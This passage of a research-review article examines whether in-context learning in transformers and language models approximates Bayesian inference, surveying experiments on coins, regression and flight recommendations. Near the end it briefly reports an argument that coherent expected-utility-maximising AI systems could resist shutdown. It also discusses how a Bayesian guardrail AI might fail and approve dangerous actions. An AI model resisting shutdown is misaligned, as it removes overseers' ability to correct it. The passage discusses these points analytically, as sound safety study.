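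The Stanford AI Lab post, which draws on both papers, interprets this as Bayesian inference with one source of evidence removed. The sentences, the set of possible labels and the format still help identify the task, which the model already learned to do in training. An ordinary learning algorithm would fail on random labels because it has no other evidence to learn from.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. A Bayesian who trusted the labels would treat each wrong label as strong evidence against the intended task. The size of the drop therefore depends on how likely label errors are under the model's prior, which nobody measured. The effect also varied. When every label was wrong, the model GPT-J kept 97 per cent of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

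The same post describes a harder case for the theory. GPT-3 almost perfectly learned an invented task that labels sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The correct labels did matter for this task, which is unlikely to have been in the training text. The post suggests that a concept may combine several variables, such as a general operation of swapping labels and a particular subject, so that a model can infer a new combination of familiar parts. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone specifies the parts in advance.

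### Small networks with a known right answer

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for real text, so researchers have trained small networks on artificial tasks where they can calculate it, as in the work on prior-data fitted networks described earlier.

Agarwal and colleagues used a secret one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After some pairs have been shown, the Bayesian prediction for a new input gives equal probability to every unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so the network cannot memorise them. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, to within 0.003 bits on average. This slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because for inputs that had not yet appeared it still misplaced about 2.7 per cent of its probability relative to the exact Bayesian prediction.

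They also gave networks a new hidden Markov model in every sequence, with its probabilities written at the start. A transformer trained on 20 steps tracked the correct entropy almost perfectly, and its error was only 0.03 bits at 50 steps. LSTMs failed, with an error of about 0.41 bits. LSTMs succeeded on Xie and colleagues' data, but that task used five fixed concepts, which a network can store in its weights. Here the network has to read a new set of probabilities and calculate with them. Which architectures approximate Bayesian inference therefore depends on the calculation the task requires.

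Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on mixtures of tasks. In one mixture, each prompt came from one of two families of linear functions. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian predictor for the mixture at every prompt length, whereas Xie and colleagues' result concerns the limit of long prompts. The match suggests that the network needn't identify the family before solving the problem, because the Bayesian average does both at once. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also reports only a small gap between a trained transformer's predictions and the Bayesian ones.

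Panwar and colleagues then changed the prior by changing the training data, which used functions built from waves of different frequencies. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the transformer's predictions showed no bias towards any of them. When low or high frequencies were more common, its predictions after a few examples in the prompt were biased towards the more common ones. With enough examples, it found the right frequencies despite this bias. This is good evidence that the bias came from the training data and not from the architecture.

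### When there are too many tasks to memorise

In these experiments, the training tasks came from the whole distribution of interest. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers on a limited number of linear functions and tested them on new ones. They compared each transformer with two Bayesian predictors. The first has a prior that includes only the training functions. The second has a bell-curve prior over all linear functions, which makes it equivalent to the standard method of ridge regression.

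The two predictors can give very different results. Suppose the only slopes in training were 2 and 4, and a prompt comes from a line with slope 2.8. The first predictor allows only the training slopes, so given enough examples, it puts almost all its probability on 2, the closer one. The second predictor's estimate approaches 2.8.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new functions. With more, they moved towards the second, ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, more data per function brought the transformer closer to the first predictor, and above it, closer to ridge regression. The transformers above the threshold could solve new problems about as well as possible because they had not minimised their training loss, which would have been lower for the first predictor.

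The simplest explanation, that the transformer remembers the training functions only vaguely, does not fully account for how well it does on new ones. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by blurring the first predictor's prior by the amount that helped that predictor most on new functions, and the transformer still did better. Something in training must favour the simpler general rule, and they suspected some form of implicit regularisation, meaning a preference that no explicit term in the loss creates.

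Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned that preference into a formula. They treat the transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one, which correspond to the two above. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing their code and data with ordinary file-compression software. A predictor that has to store thousands of tasks is complex, so the generalising one has the advantage early on. As training continues, the evidence for the memorising one accumulates and can outweigh the penalty for its complexity.

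This agrees with an odd earlier finding by Panwar and colleagues that transformers trained on 128 to 2,048 functions first learned to solve new problems and later lost the ability. The formula has only three fitted constants (α, β and γ) per type of task, but it closely predicted the outputs of transformers, including some trained under conditions not used for the fit. For linear regression, it explained 97 per cent of the variance on average.

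Raventós and colleagues found that, with very many tasks, training moved transformers only towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, having found that training still slowly moved transformers towards memorising. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold marks where forgetting becomes very slow, and a long enough training run could in principle undo the generalisation. They add that this might never happen when there are so many tasks that the two predictors hardly differ.

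### Is "non-Bayesian" just Bayesian with another prior?

Above the threshold, the transformers are still Bayesian in one sense, because they match ridge regression, which is exactly Bayesian under a bell-curve prior. Raventós and colleagues call them non-Bayesian only relative to a prior over the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian, and they include a preference for simplicity among them.

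A researcher who chooses the prior afterwards can explain any single prediction, but one prior has to account for all of a model's predictions together, and some patterns fit no prior. For example, if a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, seeing a head can never lower the probability that the next flip is a head, whatever the prior. A model that gives tails a higher probability after seeing a head is therefore not Bayesian about such a coin under any prior. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian model's predictions also can't depend on the order of the examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes another test, in which Falck and colleagues checked whether language models satisfy the martingale property.

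A second safeguard is to fix the prior before looking at the predictions. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) did this by putting the prior in the prompt. Before the target problem, the transformer received 20 small datasets from related problems, which showed what kinds of functions to expect. Changing these datasets changes the prior without changing the weights. The transformer's predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian method that was given the correct form of the prior and inferred its centre from the same datasets.

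In training, the centre of the prior was always between −8 and 8. When Zhu and colleagues tested centres outside that range with little target data, the transformer did better than the Bayesian method, whose prior excluded such values. Like Raventós and colleagues' networks, it did better by departing from the prior implied by its training. So the claim that a model uses its training frequencies as its prior is testable and sometimes false. The broader claim that some prior fits the model's behaviour is also testable, but only with many related predictions, and it becomes empty if someone proposes a new prior for each failure.

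### The rival account: gradient descent inside the network

Other researchers explain in-context learning by the algorithm that the network runs. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that a transformer effectively trains a small model on the examples while it processes the prompt. For linear regression the idea is easy to write down. Start with all the small model's weights at zero and take one gradient step of size s on the squared error. The prediction for a new input x is then

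s Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

After one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem, starting from zero weights, the prediction is a sum of the known answers yᵢ, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions, can calculate such sums, and further layers can carry out further steps. Experiments with simple transformers trained on regression problems found strong evidence that training had produced this construction.

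Researchers disagree about exactly which algorithm transformers use, even for linear regression. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the best one-layer network in their setting takes one step of gradient descent, rescaled to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a faster method that also accounts for the curvature of the loss.

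The two accounts mostly answer different questions. The Bayesian one describes what the network predicts, and the other describes how the network calculates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls them complementary. For example, suppose a prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) from a line through the origin, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the slope has a standard normal prior. The Bayesian estimate of the slope is 10/5.25, or about 1.90. Gradient descent reaches the same estimate if it includes the right penalty on large slopes and runs for long enough.

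They do conflict when the network has too few layers for that. Without the penalty, a single step of size 0.1 from zero gives a slope of 1.0, far from the Bayesian answer. Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a small network can compute. In support, they cite earlier findings that shallow transformers match gradient descent on linear regression, while larger ones converge on the Bayesian prediction.

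Raventós and colleagues' networks with few training tasks are harder to explain by gradient descent alone, because they favoured the particular functions they had been trained on. Plain gradient descent on the examples in the prompt would not favour those functions, so the networks must also be using what they learned in training, which the Bayesian account calls their prior.

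## Do large language models follow Bayes' rule, and will more capable systems?

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model, so researchers can't compare its predictions with one correct answer, as they do for small networks. But they can test whether its predictions satisfy the constraints that Bayes' rule imposes for every prior.

### A test that works for any prior

Data are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on the order in which the items arrive. Flips of a single coin are exchangeable, but daily temperatures are not, because warm days tend to follow warm days.

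For exchangeable data, a Bayesian model must have the martingale property introduced earlier, so data that it generates itself must leave its average prediction unchanged. Take the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3. Suppose the model makes up an eleventh flip using that probability. If the flip is heads, the prediction for the twelfth rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

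(2/3)(9/13) + (1/3)(8/13) = 2/3

The same holds for any prior. Intuitively, a made-up flip carries no information about the coin. Because the order of the flips doesn't matter, the eleventh and twelfth have the same probability of heads given the first ten. The probability for the twelfth is also the average over the possible results of the eleventh, so that average must equal the original prediction for the eleventh.

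*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates why this matters with a drug trial of 100 patients. After 50 patients, the company asks a language model to simulate the other 50 and uses the results to decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, its forecast for a patient depends on whether it simulates that patient 51st or 100th.

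A model can pass the test without being accurate, or even Bayesian. For example, a model that always gave heads a 10 per cent chance would pass, no matter how many heads it had seen.

### The case against, from 2024

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin flips and had it generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Departures were more common when they generated 100.

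The models did worse on other data. In the main test with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a third test, which used invented patient records where a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 30 to 70 per cent.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly epistemic uncertainty shrank with more data. For a coin, four times as many flips should roughly halve the spread of plausible values for the probability of heads. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

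Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They are right that language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, since one clear violation is enough to show this. The evidence against approximate Bayesian inference is weaker, because the datasets were small and artificial and long generated sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1 per cent chance of lapsing into some other behaviour at each step will do so at least once in 22 per cent of 25-flip sequences and 63 per cent of 100-flip sequences. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and concentrated on short sequences.

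They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins. This later stage of training teaches a model to follow requests, and the argument from prediction loss does not apply to it.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five independently generated ones removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it without lowering accuracy. A Bayesian's average prediction would not have drifted at all, but the violation looks temporary, at least for such questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average doesn't prove that the model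 has the full martingale property.

### What does incoherence cost?

The main reply to Falck and colleagues, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025), accepts their negative result and examines how much it matters by measuring the extra log loss a model incurs compared with a Bayesian predictor. After 256 results from a coin-like process, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. For comparison, a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 58 per cent chance of heads incurs an extra loss of about 0.019 bits per flip on average.

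After 256 results, though, almost any sensible method makes nearly the same prediction, so predictions after only four results are more informative. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the 7B model's four-result predictions over different orders of the same data, the averaged predictions were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian prediction and about 0.145 bits from the observed frequencies. The model therefore gave some probability to outcomes it had not yet seen, as a Bayesian would.

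The order of the data affected predictions because transformers receive information about position, which they need for ordinary text. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without this information, and these gave the same predictions whatever the order of the data.

The harm from order dependence varies widely. On factual questions with several passages of evidence, averaging over the order of the passages lowered Qwen2.5 7B's loss by 0.104 nats per token, equivalent to raising the right token's probability by about 11 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was only about 1 per cent. Even when average loss is low, small errors can build up in the drug-trial example as the model generates one patient after another.

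### Do models update by the right amount?

A model can be coherent about data it generates and still learn too much or too little from real data. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that all the models they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning hardly changed their predictions when told how biased the coin was, but did change them when shown flips.

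To study how language models update their predictions, Gupta and colleagues used a coin whose chance of heads switched from 75 to 25 per cent after 50 flips. The models' predictions resembled Bayesian updating with a fading memory, in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a constant γ. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a flip ten places back counted 28 per cent as much as the latest. For the instruction-tuned version, γ was 0.47, so a flip that far back had almost no weight.

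Fading memory is not Bayesian for a coin with a fixed bias, because it makes the order of the flips matter. It is reasonable if the bias might change, as it did here, so the experiment can't distinguish a faulty update from a reasonable belief that the bias might change. The martingale test can't detect fading memory, because flips sampled from the model's own predictions leave its average prediction unchanged under this rule.

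*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on coins with a fixed bias, showing them 100 flips one at a time. Smaller models' predictions were often too close to 50 per cent, while larger models' predictions were frequently too close to 0 or 100. In a second task, models had to identify which of four types a film viewer belonged to and then predict a rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

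When the evidence was a sentence, models updated too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured, for example, how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised the odds that a model would name Jane Austen over Shakespeare as a favourite author. It compared this change with the one Bayes' rule requires, given the probability the same model assigned to the sentence for an admirer of each author. The correlation between actual and required updates rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion weights.

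A model's updates can correlate highly with the required ones and still be the wrong size. Even in that Qwen model, the actual changes in log odds were on average about 0.48 times the required ones, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by about three. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this. It may be partly a measurement problem, since noise in the required updates would also make the response look too small. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes *EvolveCast*, a study of forecasts before and after news items. *EvolveCast* also reported updates that were too small, but did not directly compare their size with that of human forecasters' updates.

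| Test | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion weights | No clear improvement, and the largest often did worse |
| Coins (Samanta and colleagues) | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 3 to 70 billion | Better at telling coins apart, but often too extreme |
| Coins (Chlon and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion | Extra loss fell from 0.020 to 0.011 bits |
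| Sentences (Imran and colleagues) | Five families, up to 15 billion | Higher correlation, but updates less than half the required size |

Larger models did better in most of these tests, but they did not reliably give the Bayesian answer. All the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Training and reasoning help more than size

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues had language models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. There were 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a computer program, the Bayesian Assistant, to apply Bayes' rule exactly. After five rounds, the program chose correctly 81 per cent of the time. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, chose correctly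 58 per cent of the time, and most of the language models improved little after the first round.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models, either on the correct answers or on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. Random guessing would score 33 per cent.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Fine-tuned on the Bayesian Assistant |
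|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, worked better than training on the correct answers. This is probably because the recommendations depend only on what the user has revealed so far, whereas the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that cannot yet be inferred. Although Gemma was fine-tuned only on flights, its accuracy also rose from 37 to 66 per cent on hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent on real products in a simulated web shop.

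With human users, the original models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the strong start to a good prior, since most people prefer cheap flights. Accuracy alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the models were updating.

Results for models from 2026 are few but more favourable. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In one task, a model had to classify invented proteins from a series of experiments. They generated new classes and measurements for every test, so the model could not rely on memory, and they supplied the prior. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Modern models that reasoned step by step calculated the posterior exactly where a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than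 ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no formula.

These results show that a language model can do Bayesian updating when someone states the problem in probabilities. They don't show whether it does so unprompted, with a prior of its own.

### From predictor to agent

A Bayesian agent must also keep its beliefs consistent from one situation to the next and choose actions by their expected value. One reason to expect this of capable systems is that good updating improves performance. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that a Bayesian predictor adapts faster, on average over its training tasks, than any other, so training that rewards quick adaptation should favour it. In the clearest example, Mikulik and colleagues trained agents to play slot machines using reward alone, and the agents came close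 to the Bayes-optimal strategy.

Imran and colleagues argue that if larger models update more coherently and also have coherent preferences, they may come to resemble expected-utility maximisers, which could resist shutdown if their preferences conflict with people's. Their experiment measured only the models' beliefs, not their preferences.

The slot machines were simple enough to solve exactly, and the training directly tested the skill in question. Language models go through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and the reward may not favour accurate probabilities. Suppose answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and B is right otherwise. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if the reward is one point for a correct answer, always choosing A earns 0.6 points on average, while choosing A 60 per cent of the time earns only 0.52. Reinforcement learning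 with this reward therefore pushes the output towards certainty. The network may still need an accurate internal estimate to identify A as the better choice, but its output probabilities no longer reflect that estimate.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such internal beliefs in Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant matched that program's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from the internal activity of both versions. They then altered those beliefs and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The Bayes-trained version scored 77 per cent on this test, while the other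 scored 52 per cent, close to chance.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the decoded beliefs into an exact expected-value calculation. This raised the Bayes-trained version's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant by only 2 points, so the model was already choosing about as well as its imperfect beliefs allowed. It therefore comes fairly close to being a Bayesian agent within this one task. But it was trained on a Bayesian agent's choices, so the result is little evidence about whether other training would produce a similar agent.

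Beliefs also need to be stable across conversations. Filbry and colleagues test this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that a bill will pass in one conversation, and a 50 per cent chance that it will fail in another. Either answer may be reasonable by itself, but someone who bought a $1 bet on each outcome at those prices would pay $1.10 and always get back $1. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, within a single long interaction, models' updates became less Bayesian as a game went on.

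A fully Bayesian agent must also choose by expected value. Smolin and Wilder gave models differently worded instructions that should all lead an agent that maximises expected value to the same decision. One version says to act if the probability of an event exceeds 33 per cent, another says that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offers a bet at 2 to 1. Yamin and colleagues consider this standard too strict as a test of whether an agent has beliefs, since an agent that usually but not always chooses the better option would have beliefs without being fully Bayesian.

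More capable systems will also face harder problems. Thirty independent yes-or-no preferences allow over a billion possible profiles of a person, and most real questions have no complete list of hypotheses. Exact Bayesian inference is usually infeasible, so even a very capable system has to approximate it. Greater capability should improve these approximations where good predictions earn reward, but the evidence so far does not imply that the remaining errors will be coherent.

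### Building a Bayesian predictor on purpose

Yoshua Bengio treats Bayesian prediction as a design goal. His proposed Scientist AI would estimate how probable different explanations of the data are and average over them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

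This approach deliberately separates the predictor from the agent, so it doesn't rely on ordinary training to produce either one. But it needs a good approximation to an average over a vast number of explanations, and obtaining one is the central difficulty of Bayesian deep learning. Pituk and colleagues found that common approximations fail to update consistently, so the guardrail's approximation may have the same problem. If the guardrail gives too little weight to an explanation under which an action is dangerous, it could confidently approve the action.
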